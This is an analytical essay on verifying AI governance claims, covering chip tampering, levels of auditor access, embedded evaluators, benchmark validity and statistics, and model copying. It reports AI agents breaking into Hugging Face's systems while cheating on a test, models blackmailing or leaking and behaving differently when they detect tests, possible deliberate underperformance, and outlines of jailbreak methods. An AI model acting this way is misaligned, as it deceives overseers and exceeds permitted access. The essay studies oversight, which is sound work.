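Shavit accepts that someone who owns a chip and has unlimited time with it can probably defeat its security, but argues that most physical attacks damage the chip, and an inspector needs to find only one damaged chip from a large run. Ansari adds that even a state with specialist laboratories couldn't alter thousands of chips one by one. He thinks governments should aim for hardware that shows signs of tampering, because tamper-proof hardware is unrealistic. These arguments are persuasive for attacks on finished chips, but they don't help against a backdoor added during design or manufacture, which would affect every chip and leave no damage to find. Open designs that all sides can examine would reduce that risk, but a factory might not follow the design.

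The privacy objection applies even if inspectors collect only power readings, because a probe that detects secret training might also expose information the scheme should protect. Gargiulo and Kulp note that attackers have used physical signals to work out the structure of AI models and even to reconstruct users' text. A slower probe might partly reduce this risk. Their detector worked almost as well when they kept only one reading in 256, or about 39,000 a second. Taking fewer readings should reveal less, but someone would have to test how much less.

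Shavit's scheme requires more resources as the amount of training grows. Re-running a tenth of the Llama 3.1 405B run would take 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the developer would also have to store many checkpoints, which can each take up terabytes. Shavit thinks developers would accept a 1% overhead much more readily than a 20% one, and warns that very strict verification could make countries less likely to comply. He hopes for less demanding tests that would trigger a full re-run only when something looks wrong. Workload classification could be one such test.

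Chips already sold are the hardest problem. In 2023 Shavit wrote that companies had sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the necessary security features, and that governments might be unable to upgrade those chips or even find them. But he argues that old chips matter less as new ones get faster, and that the largest training runs will need more chips than anyone could gather unnoticed. External probes and gateways would also help with old chips, if inspectors know where the chips are.

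That answer works for giant training runs but not for the research that makes smaller runs more capable. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an estimate that about half of the new techniques in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 came from experiments that used the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

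## How much access to models do outside researchers need, and how can they get it?

Finding out what a model can do requires examining the model itself, since even knowing exactly how much compute went into it is not enough. Developers mostly decide who may examine a model and how closely. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) sets out which tests each kind of access allows. At the time, as far as was publicly known, outside auditors of the leading closed models had worked from outputs and a few summary documents.

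Casper and colleagues add two categories of access to the usual black-box, grey-box and white-box. "Outside-the-box" access covers information about the model, such as code, training data, internal test results and details of its deployment. "De facto white-box" access lets an auditor run any analysis on the model's internals but not copy the weights.

### One question at four levels

Suppose a developer claims that its model cannot give useful help with making a biological weapon, and an auditor has to check.

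With outputs only, the auditor can ask for help in thousands of ways. One useful answer disproves the claim, but no number of refusals proves it. If n randomly chosen prompts all fail to get a harmful answer, the auditor can be 95% confident that the true failure rate p is below about 3/n, because:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ 0.05 when p = 3/n

If an auditor sends a model 10,000 prompts and gets no harmful answers, the 95% upper confidence bound on the rate of harmful answers is about 0.03%. This bound applies only to prompts like the ones tested, and an attacker will look for different ones. The auditor also can't tell from the answers alone whether the model lacks the knowledge, has learned to refuse, or sits behind a filter that blocks the answer.

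Documents and logs help to separate these explanations. They may show that the developer removed virology papers from the training data, or that it relied on a filter. If the developer removed only English papers, the auditor knows to test other languages. But the auditor depends on what the developer wrote down and chose to hand over. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, examined part of a risk report by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). The report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests and a staff survey. METR had seen some of this evidence through other projects, but did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave it out.

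Access to some internals can guide an auditor's search for prompts that get past a model's refusals. An auditor who sees only outputs can't tell which failed prompts came close to working. If the auditor can also see the probability the model assigns to each possible next token, the start of a real answer may turn out to have been the second most likely response. The auditor can then adjust the prompt step by step to make that answer more likely.

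Full access to the weights allows much stronger tests. The auditor can calculate which changes to a prompt would most increase the chance of a harmful answer, and automate the search. They can also fine-tune the model to stop refusing and then test what it can do. If it gives competent instructions, the refusals were hiding a dangerous ability. If long and varied fine-tuning reveals no such ability, the developer's claim has much better support, though someone with more compute or better data might still succeed.

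Access to the weights doesn't replace access to documents, however, because an auditor with a complete copy of a model still can't tell from it how the developer chose the data or why the developer dismissed a warning. Casper and colleagues therefore treat outside-the-box access as a separate kind of access rather than a step towards getting the weights.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that any audit should have at least black-box access, because testing outputs provides concrete evidence about the actual system, works whatever the system's design, and carries less risk than deeper access. It differs mainly in emphasis from the paper arguing that outputs are not enough. A regulator could accept both by requiring black-box access everywhere and deeper access where the stakes justify it.

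Even testing a model's outputs is of little use if the auditor gets the wrong version. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute found a way around GPT-5.5's safeguards in six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it fixed the problem, but the institute could not properly test the final configuration.

In practice, access also doesn't fit neatly into one of the four levels. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI provided the final model, a "railfree" version without the usual safeguards, the model's unedited written reasoning and answers to a questionnaire. A railfree version lets an auditor test the model without its filters and without seeing any weights. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's published account.

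### Access without a copy

In a 2023 working paper, *Structured access for third-party research on frontier AI models*, Ben Bucknall and Robert Trager, two of the Oxford researchers behind the open-problems paper, considered how structured access could support outside research. Developers can give researchers access while keeping control of the weights by using a research interface, a secure room, or computing methods that keep each side's data hidden from the other.

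With a research interface, the model stays on the developer's computers, and researchers send in analyses and receive the results. The developer has to provide engineering time and compute, but researchers can work from anywhere. Limiting how much data comes out makes the weights hard to steal. The weights of Llama 3.1 405B take up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, so a researcher allowed one gigabyte a day would need more than two years to extract them, even if every byte went toward copying them.

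The same limit does almost nothing to protect trade secrets, because a description of a new training method can fit on one page. Developers therefore have reason to worry about deep access even when stealing the weights is practically impossible. Privacy also needs separate protection, since a few lines from a user log can reveal someone's illness.

A secure room lets researchers work on the company's premises, using its equipment. OpenAI allowed something like this after July 2026, when its AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that two METR employees and a researcher from another non-profit were given two days on site at first, and eventually six. They published their findings, but had so much material to read that they left much of the analysis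 to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. Access to more documents would not have helped much without more time to read them.

Visitors to a secure room can also remember secrets and reveal them later, so security still depends on contracts and discipline. METR (2026) assigns sensitive information to one of six confidentiality levels, from public to siloed within the organisation, partly to limit how much any one employee knows.

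Privacy-preserving computation requires less trust in people but is far slower. The Cambridge prototype for attestable audits ran about a hundred times slower in its secure enclave than on an ordinary graphics chip. At that rate, a test with 1,000 answers of 500 tokens each would take about three days instead of 41 minutes. That is tolerable for a final check, but not for a researcher who wants to see the result of one idea before trying another.

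Outside testing can also be dangerous. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that models had gone beyond the intended boundaries of tests at two outside partners. Some cyber tests lower a model's safeguards to measure what it can do, so an evaluator needs secure computers as well as trustworthy staff.

### Researchers without an invitation

Most university researchers have no special agreement with a developer and use the same service as any customer. To check whether a model refuses dangerous requests, they have to send it dangerous requests, which the company's terms may forbid. They therefore risk having their accounts closed or being sued.

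In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre and colleagues asked companies for two voluntary commitments. A legal safe harbour would protect researchers from being sued if they test models in good faith and follow established rules for reporting security flaws. A technical safe harbour would stop companies from closing researchers' accounts because of such testing. The second matters because legal protection is little help to researchers who can no longer use the model.

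A criminal could claim to be a researcher, so the proposal would protect only research that follows the reporting rules. Software companies have long offered security researchers similar terms. Longpre and colleagues insist, though, that companies should not have sole discretion to decide who acted in good faith. Meta and Anthropic had reserved that decision for themselves in early 2024. Such a policy gives researchers the least protection after they have found something embarrassing, which is when they most need it.

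Longpre and a larger group extended the idea in 2025 in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. They proposed a standard form for reporting flaws, company programmes that accept a wide range of reports and include a safe harbour, and a shared system for sending reports to everyone affected. Sharing reports matters because a prompt that bypasses the safeguards on one company's model often works on another's, and the researcher may not know whom to tell.

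The companies' most visible commitments since then concern invited evaluators. An agreement between OpenAI and an invited evaluator does not help a doctoral student who finds a flaw as an ordinary customer.

### Can tests of behaviour support the claims that laws rely on?

Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that regulators rely on model outputs to prove more than they can. They focus mainly on claims that something is absent, such as a hidden objective, a goal that a model pursues without revealing it. A model that behaves well only during tests produces the same record as one that always behaves well, so a regulator can't use the record to distinguish them.

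Seth and Sankarapu coded 21 laws, guidelines and other governance documents to show how widespread the problem is. They judged how much model access is needed to produce the evidence each document accepts, and compared this with the deepest access that evaluators such as METR routinely had under voluntary agreements in 2024–25. A document is rated green if the evaluators' access is enough, amber if structured access could close the gap, and red if closing it would require access that nobody yet provides at scale.

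Of the seven cases discussed in detail, California's SB 53 is rated red. The EU AI Act's duties for models with systemic risk are rated amber, as are documents from South Korea, India, the Council of Europe and the OECD. Only Singapore's AI Verify, which breaks broad principles into specific tests, is rated partly green.

The coding is less solid than the argument behind it. The EU and California have the same access code, outputs plus documents, but different colours. They differ because Seth and Sankarapu judged that California's claims about catastrophic risk need evidence from inside the model, which the access code does not show. They also rank documents between outputs and internals on a single scale, which they attribute to Casper and colleagues, although Casper and colleagues treat documents as a separate kind of access. Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that they checked only four of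 the 21 documents they coded against the primary legal text, but they report that the overall result holds under other plausible codings.

The word "demands" in the title also overstates what the laws require. A company can meet SB 53's publication and reporting duties without proving anything about hidden goals. The paper does distinguish what satisfies a law from what an outsider can verify, and it measures only what an outsider can verify.

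Its conclusion is that laws should state what behavioural tests can establish and treat claims of absence differently from claims about specific, measurable abilities. It also proposes a pilot in which a developer backs a claim, such as that its model reliably refuses to help with biological weapons, with three kinds of evidence from inside the model:

- A probe, which is a simple classifier, reads the model's internal activity and predicts whether a prompt asks for such help.
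- An intervention shows which parts of the model cause the refusal, because disabling them makes the refusals much less frequent.
- A comparison of the model before and after safety training shows that the training produced this mechanism.

An outside verifier would repeat all three in a secure enclave, with minimum scores set in advance, and publish the result even if it was a failure. Some evidence suggests that probes can work. In one set of tests the paper cites, they caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. Seth and Sankarapu think enclaves can already handle probes and smaller interventions on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, but cannot yet handle the full set of tests on models above 405 billion, which are the ones that worry regulators most.

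The best reply is that evidence from inside a model could be just as fragile. A probe may detect a pattern that merely tends to accompany deception, and a developer could train a model to pass the probe. Seth and Sankarapu call this the strongest objection to their proposal, and answer that three methods are harder to fool than one. Using three methods helps less than it seems to, because the developer supplies all three kinds of evidence and the verifier follows the developer's code, so one mistake or trick could affect all of them. Seth and Sankarapu accept that if the pilot fails, governments should narrow the claims they ask companies to support.

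A more practical reply is to design safeguards that would still work if the model had a hidden objective. Seth and Sankarapu say this answers a different question, because it limits what a model can do without establishing what the model is like. But a regulator who wants to prevent harm may care more about the limit.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. Six companies then signed a White House accord. It included a voluntary pledge to work with an independent auditor or evaluator, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

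Anthropic's terms for METR come closest to the promise. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported on 15 October that six METR employees had company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, described an arrangement with four evaluators and narrower projects.

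| Evaluator | Company | Task | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Assess risks, incidents and safety practices | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | Review the chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Needs approval to publish |
| Faculty, part of Accenture | Anthropic | Test models and try to make them misbehave | More limited access and publication rights than METR |
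| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Look for attempts by models to undermine human control: six staff, four months | OpenAI selects the employees it can speak to freely |
| METR | OpenAI | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR's own proposal |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Judge the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests: six weeks | Cannot publish results on internal-only models |
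| Goodfire | OpenAI | Analyse models' internals during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

OpenAI gives outside evaluators access to material that outsiders rarely see, including unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, though each evaluator gets only part of it. But Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the projects but objects that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

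Evaluators' access to staff is disputed. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, says that employees help evaluators find their blind spots, and complains that nobody has access to the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, that no standards exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Apollo may publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can report OpenAI's refusal to confirm something.

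Employees may also be afraid to talk. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them believe the real reason was how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni told the company's oversight bodies that the dismissals had frightened former colleagues. They are hardly neutral, but the dismissals could make employees more careful even if they don't know who is right.

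Secrets that matter to safety are the hardest to handle. A source told Reuters that information that companies regard as valuable intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can remove narrowly defined information, and METR can publicly dispute a removal without revealing what was removed. This seems a fair compromise for customer data, but it is less satisfactory for the model's architecture, which METR does not see at all.

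Transluce's terms are more restrictive. It controls its report, but OpenAI can request redactions and forbids it to publish results on models used only inside the company. Those models may be more capable than any the public can use. The full version goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which is outside the company's management, but not to the public.

UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* reports that Anthropic compares its arrangement to the inspectors whom regulators place in large banks. But those inspectors answer to a public authority, and a bank can't choose them. Anthropic also pays Accenture directly for Faculty's work, and Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators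 should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Transluce accepts only compute, equipment and workspace from OpenAI, which protects its independence but means it must find funding elsewhere.

None of the evaluators in the table is a university. The conditions would suit few academics, because the work requires staff on site for weeks or months, and a doctoral student may not be able to build a thesis on results that a company can redact. Universities have influenced the arrangements indirectly. Three Apollo researchers, including its head, Marius Hobbhahn, wrote the 2024 paper on black-box access with colleagues from MIT, Harvard and other universities. University groups can also develop audit methods on open-weight models, which they can study in full, but an evaluator with deeper access would have to check whether those methods work on the most capable closed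 models.

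## What would make an AI evaluation sound enough for a law to rest on?

Even an evaluator with complete access to a model can run a bad test. Suppose an AI agent tells people whether they qualify for a state benefit, the law requires it to be accurate, and the developer reports a score of 90%. The regulator has to ask whether the test has construct validity, meaning that it measures correct decisions about real applicants and not only knowledge of the rules. The test also has to be reliable, so that the same agent would score about the same if tested again next week, and the regulator needs an estimate of how far the score might be from the true figure. It should be hard for the developer to raise the score without improving the agent. The test cases should represent the agent's actual users, including those who describe their circumstances badly.

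Anka Reuel, who co-led the open-problems paper, discussed a benefits agent at a conference in Washington in March 2026. According to FAR.AI's *Technical Innovations for AI Policy 2026* (2026), she showed that the agent's reported accuracy of 90% could mean a true accuracy anywhere from 72% to 100%, and could hide very different kinds of failure. Her other example was HealthBench, a medical benchmark that OpenAI used to support its claim that GPT-5 can help people make decisions about their health. Reuel objected that OpenAI had not matched the test items to recognised medical conditions or shown that scores predict patient outcomes.

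Researchers build most benchmarks to rank models, and a test can rank models well without meeting a regulator's needs. If 10% of the answer key is wrong, every good model loses about the same number of points and the order may hardly change, but a model that answered every question correctly would score only about 90% and miss a legal pass mark of 95%. Researchers also prefer hard questions, because questions that every model gets right don't help to rank them, so the score is a poor guide to how often a product fails at ordinary tasks. *BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) concludes that most benchmarks can compare models but can't provide an absolute measure.

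### From a legal phrase to a score

Abilities such as reasoning, like democracy and ideology, are hard to measure because nobody can observe them directly and people disagree about what the words mean. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) therefore borrow a four-level framework from political science in *Position*. An evaluator starts with a broad concept, narrows it to an explicit definition that names observable signs, builds a test from that definition, and uses it to produce a score. They argue that machine learning researchers often jump straight from the concept to the test, which makes it hard to know what the test measures.

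An explicit definition can also be criticised by people who can't read code. In Wallach and colleagues' main example, a team measures text that demeans social groups by counting certain patterns, such as comparing a group to animals. A disabled person might point out that the list omits calling disabled people "inspirational", but would have much more trouble finding that omission in a scoring program. Chouldechova, Atalla and Barocas (2024), in *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities*, add that evaluators must define the context of use and the metric as carefully as the concept. This work takes time and expertise, and Agarwal, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems*, have built two AI tools to help.

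The EU AI Act's phrase "high-impact capabilities" is a good test of the framework because a model that has them counts as a systemic risk and its provider has extra duties.

| Level | For "high-impact capabilities" | How validity can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Concept | Abilities great enough to create systemic risk | People disagree about which abilities those are |
| Definition | Abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models | General ability may not track a particular danger |
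| Test | Questions on general knowledge, science, maths and programming | Missing subjects, wrong answer keys, questions the model has already seen |
| Score | A weighted sum, compared with a reference model's | Failed runs, chance, an outdated reference model |

The last two rows come from Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. The study is outside advice, not the Commission's position, and they call their data a mock example with many known failures. But they published the numbers, so a reader can see how the legal phrase is turned into a score.

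They ran 33 models on four benchmarks. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU, and GPQA-diamond consists of questions that can take a human expert more than half an hour. MATH-level-5 is the hardest level of a set of maths problems, and HumanEval tests programming. The team then used principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighted combination of results that captures as much as possible of the difference between models. The formula multiplies each result, as a fraction between 0 and 1, by a weight, adds up the products and subtracts a constant. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, with the benchmarks in the order above, this gives:

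2.60 × 0.735 + 3.27 × 0.439 + 2.30 × 0.476 + 1.98 × 0.902 − 5.25 ≈ 0.98

With unrounded weights the score is 0.99. The team used GPT-4o as the reference model. Any model that scores at least as high would have high-impact capabilities.

Under Recital 111 of the EU AI Act, benchmarks for this purpose should be "strong predictors" of systemic risk as well as of general ability. The formula measures only general ability, and it captures 69% of the variation in the models' results. A model that was exceptional at biology and ordinary at everything else could get an ordinary score. Hobbhahn and colleagues accept that programming tests would not help assess biological abilities, and they leave open whether their method is suitable for classifying models as systemic risks.

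Tests of the same ability should agree with each other, and should agree less with tests of different abilities. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes these two criteria as the core of construct validity. The four benchmarks broadly agree, since each gets nearly equal weight once the team has put the results on a common scale. But they might agree because they all reward general ability, or because they all reward something less interesting, such as answering in the required format.

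DeepSeek-R1 is an example of the second problem. It came third from last, below the much older and smaller Llama 2 7B, because it kept running out of tokens before submitting an answer. Llama 2 7B's score of 73% on the hardest maths problems is also odd, since GPT-4o scored 48%. The team filled in a few missing results statistically, and this may be one of them. A regulator who receives only the final scores, rather than the full table, won't notice such entries.

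Hobbhahn and colleagues checked their method by removing one benchmark at a time, and only 3% to 5% of model pairs changed order. They consider this robust enough for all practical purposes. But a stable ranking can still be wrong. DeepSeek-R1 did badly on all four benchmarks, so it would rank low whichever one was removed. The pairs that matter most for a legal threshold are also those closest to it, where small changes are most likely to reverse the order.

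The choice of reference model matters even more. With GPT-4o as the reference, nine of the 33 models count as having high-impact capabilities. With o1-preview, which OpenAI released four months later, only two do. The study rightly leaves this choice to the enforcement authority, because the choice depends on law, policy and risk. It also recommends reviewing the whole method every six months.

Despite its faults, the exercise supports using benchmarks alongside compute. DeepSeek-V3, which is below the EU's compute threshold, scored 1.83, while Llama 3.1 405B, which is above it, scored 0.52. If those scores are roughly right, benchmarks can be used to identify capable models that the compute threshold misses.

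### What audits of benchmarks have found

Two university-led audits suggest that weak measurement is common beyond this example. For BetterBench, a team mostly from Stanford interviewed more than 20 policymakers, developers, researchers and users, and drew up 46 criteria for a good benchmark. At least two authors gave each of 24 benchmarks a score from 0 to 15 on every criterion.

Fourteen of the 24 benchmarks reported neither repeated runs nor an estimate of statistical uncertainty. Seventeen had no easy way to reproduce the original results, and four more let users reproduce only some of them. MMLU, one of the most widely used, had the lowest overall score, 5.5, while GPQA scored 11.0. Yet developers reported results on both side by side without mentioning the difference in quality, and the UK AI Security Institute included both benchmarks in its testing software.

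Reuel and colleagues gave every criterion equal weight, so comments in the code counted as much as statistical significance. They also did not assess construct validity, because that would need specialists in each subject. A benchmark could therefore score highly for being well documented and easy to run while measuring the wrong thing.

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined the validity of language model benchmarks. The Oxford-led team used keywords, AI screening and human checks to narrow 46,114 papers from leading machine learning and language processing conferences to 445 that introduced such benchmarks. Twenty-nine experts then recorded what each benchmark was meant to measure, which tasks it used, how it scored answers and what its authors claimed.

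Among the results were:

- 78.2% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but almost half of those definitions were contested.
- Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.
- 53.4% of the papers offered evidence of construct validity.
- Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

The 53.4% figure is generous because it counts papers that offered any evidence, however weak. The judgements are also fairly uncertain. When two reviewers read the same 46 papers, their agreement score was 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The review left out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, which a regulator may well encounter. None of this makes the 16% figure look much better, since it is fairly easy to see whether a paper reports an error margin.

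Bean and colleagues use GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, to show how a sound test can be used to justify a claim it doesn't support. They consider it generally valid for measuring performance on school maths. But its creators also presented it as a way to study reasoning, and the problems test reading comprehension as well. Models did significantly worse on new questions of the same kind, which suggests they had seen some of the originals in training. A law that relied on GSM8K to measure "reasoning ability" would have all these problems.

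### How much a score can prove

Statistics can't make an invalid test valid, but they can show how much weight a valid one will bear. Suppose the benefits agent answers 90% of 200 questions correctly, and the questions are an independent random sample of the cases it will meet. The usual 95% margin of error is:

1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 200) ≈ 0.042

If an agent scores 90% on 200 questions, its true accuracy is probably between about 86% and 94%. Halving that margin would take four times as many questions. If a second agent scores 87% on another 200 questions, the margin on the difference is about 6 points, so a regulator can't tell which agent is better. Giving both agents the same questions and comparing their answers question by question would usually be more precise.

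Questions are often not independent. If the 200 questions come from 40 case files with five questions each, an agent that misreads a file may get several of them wrong. With a correlation of 0.5 between answers about the same file, the 200 questions contain only as much information as 67 independent ones:

200 / (1 + 4 × 0.5) ≈ 67

The margin then grows from 4 points to about 7.

A pass mark turns this uncertainty into a legal problem. If the law requires 90% accuracy, an agent with a true accuracy of 88% will pass a test of 200 independent questions about 23% of the time. A regulator could require the lower end of the range to be above 90%, but an agent would have to score about 94% to pass, and some agents that meet the legal standard would fail. A statistician can calculate both error rates, but whether the developer or the public should bear the risk of error is a question about the burden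 of proof, and lawyers have much more experience with such questions.

The same calculation applies to the EU example. Mistral Large scored 0.94, just below GPT-4o's 0.99. GPQA-diamond has only 198 questions, so sampling error on that benchmark alone could move Mistral Large's score by about 0.22 in either direction. Four more correct answers would have put it over the threshold.

Tests for rare failures need far more trials. By the 3/n rule from the biological weapons example, a system that passes 300 independent trials without a failure could still have a true failure rate of about 1%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a service that handles a million requests a day could fail 10,000 times a day. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million trials without a failure.

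### Faulty questions in respected tests

Margins of error account only for chance in the evaluator's choice of questions, not for mistakes in scoring. In 2026 researchers found serious faults in two of the most respected AI benchmarks.

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real software problems that people had reviewed for quality. A model writes a fix, and test programs check whether it works. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) reports on an audit that OpenAI released in February. OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of them had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. It also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems, and said the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability.

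OpenAI chose the problems because models failed them, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But even if the other 362 problems were perfect, about 16% of the total would be faulty. A programmer who solved every problem correctly could score as low as 84%, while a model that reproduced the expected solutions from its training data could score higher.

FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very difficult maths problems, had even more errors. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) accompanied a corrected version that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Difficult questions are useful for telling the best models apart, but few people can check the answers.

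Both organisations deserve credit for publishing the faults. A ranking may still be useful despite them, but a legal decision might not hold up, because a company that lost access to a market over a few points could reasonably challenge the answer key in court. Hobbhahn and colleagues suggested adding 50 problems from SWE-bench Verified to their EU test to save money. A random 50 would include about eight faulty problems, and the score of a model that solved half of the 50 would have a margin of error of 14 percentage points.

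### When companies and models game the test

Companies normally want high scores, and may train a model on questions similar to those in the test. A law that attaches duties to high scores gives them a reason to want low ones. They could train the model to do badly on the test, or run the test in a way that doesn't bring out the model's full ability.

Hobbhahn and colleagues expect reputation to discourage providers from deliberately scoring low, because customers would take a low score as a sign of a poor product. That is less reassuring if the provider can advertise a better score from a different set-up, or has no plans to sell the model. Their other safeguards seem stronger. The authority could keep some questions secret, specify exactly how to run the test, and use its own score if it followed the provider's stated method and got a much higher one.

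Models can also recognise tests. OpenAI's agents plainly did before they broke into Hugging Face. Seth and Sankarapu cite Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), in which models from several developers resorted to blackmail or leaked information when their goals conflicted with their employer's, and could distinguish tests from real use. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed someone in 55% of the runs where it stated that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of the runs where it stated that it was in a test. The researchers did not randomly assign what the model believed, so that belief may not have caused the whole difference. A regulator who saw only the second group of runs would still badly underestimate the problem.

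Even 300,000 trials without a failure may be weak evidence about real use if the model behaves differently when it detects a test. More realistic tests would help, but evaluators will have to keep improving them as models get better at noticing small clues.

A regulator can also compare test results with what happens after release. Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) give an example from medicine in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*. Reports to a US database of side effects helped link a COVID-19 vaccine to heart inflammation, which led to a warning and a change in the recommended dosage for males aged 12 to 17. An AI incident database could similarly reveal failures that didn't appear in tests, although only after someone has been harmed.

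### Should laws require evaluations before the science is ready?

EU law already relies on AI evaluations. Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art".

The case for waiting is that a bad test can do more harm once a law depends on it. The public may trust a product because it passed, and developers will concentrate on passing. Tests also go out of date faster than laws. Weidinger and colleagues complain that researchers build static benchmarks expecting them to become much less useful, or obsolete, within months. Formal standards, meanwhile, are slow to write. At the Washington conference, Ze Shen Chin, who works with Oxford's AIGI, said that the European committee writing standards for the AI Act had missed deadlines in April and August 2025. Until the standards are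 ready, "the state of the art" is a weak requirement, because the academic audits found that most benchmarks come without error margins.

Cost is another objection. Running HELM, Stanford's evaluation suite, once on 30 models in 2022 cost $38,000 in fees for the commercial models and took 20,000 hours on Nvidia A100 chips for the open ones. A company that trains models above the EU's compute threshold can easily cover this, but it is a lot for a university group that wants to check the company's results.

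Supporters of early requirements can point to car safety. According to Weidinger and colleagues, policy first concentrated on drivers, through education, licences and laws against drunk driving, but deaths kept rising. In 1966 the United States passed a law that led to a federal agency for vehicle safety. The agency tested cars, enforced standards and ordered recalls while the idea of a safe car continued to develop. European rules later extended that idea to include the safety of pedestrians and cyclists. Waiting for a finished definition of safety would have delayed the agency that helped to improve that definition.

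Weidinger and colleagues cite an official estimate that vehicle safety measures saved 613,501 lives in the United States between 1960 and 2012. The period starts six years before the law, so the law can't account for all of them. The comparison with AI is also imperfect, because an AI model may behave differently when it detects a test, which a car in a crash test doesn't do, and people agree much more about what counts as a road death than about what counts as reasoning. But the history is good evidence that legislators can require testing before anyone has perfected the tests, provided that an agency has the money and authority to improve them.

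A law could avoid much of the disagreement by separating the duty to test from the legal effect of the score. Legislators can require companies to run evaluations and publish the methods, error margins and known faults long before the science is mature, and the reports would help researchers to improve it. Making a company's duties depend on a score requires much better evidence, especially if a low score would reduce those duties. A high score on an imperfect test is a reasonable ground for examining a model more closely, because the provider can still contest the result. But a model may score low because it ran out of tokens, failed a faulty question or recognised the test, so a low score is a poor reason to stop examining it.

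The procedure in the EU study takes that risk to save money. In its illustrative version, any model that scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro drops out immediately. DeepSeek-R1 scored 49.9% in the study's faulty run, so the regulator would never have run the remaining tests on it. A safer procedure would rerun tests that gave surprising results, and exempt a model only if other evidence also suggested that it was weak. The EU AI Act's *Annex XIII* already lists other evidence that the Commission must consider when it designates a model, such as the model's size, its training data and the kinds of input it accepts.

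Implementing rules published on EUR-Lex let the Commission specify how and by when a provider must give it access to a model for an evaluation, so it doesn't have to rely on the provider's own tests. The Commission also keeps a lot of discretion over which models count as "the most advanced", as the law blog Technology's Legal Edge points out. This lets it replace a bad benchmark without new legislation, but makes it harder for a company to predict whether its model will qualify.

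## Does a language model contain copies of the books it was trained on?

Some language models contain a nearly complete copy of a few books and hardly any of most others. It isn't settled whether the text inside a model is legally a copy. Lawyers and computer scientists have worked together since 2023, often as co-authors, on how much text models contain and whether it counts as a copy. A. Feder Cooper, a computer scientist now at Yale who led the GenLaw workshop report, has written several of the main papers with a law professor, either Mark Lemley of Stanford or James Grimmelmann of Cornell.

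More than a hundred pending lawsuits claim that generative AI infringes copyright, according to Lemley and Cooper's *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026). The plaintiffs may object to copying books for training, to the finished model, or to its output. Until November 2025, courts paid little attention to the model itself. But if a model is a copy of a book, anyone who downloads the model makes another copy, even if nobody uses it to generate a passage from the book.

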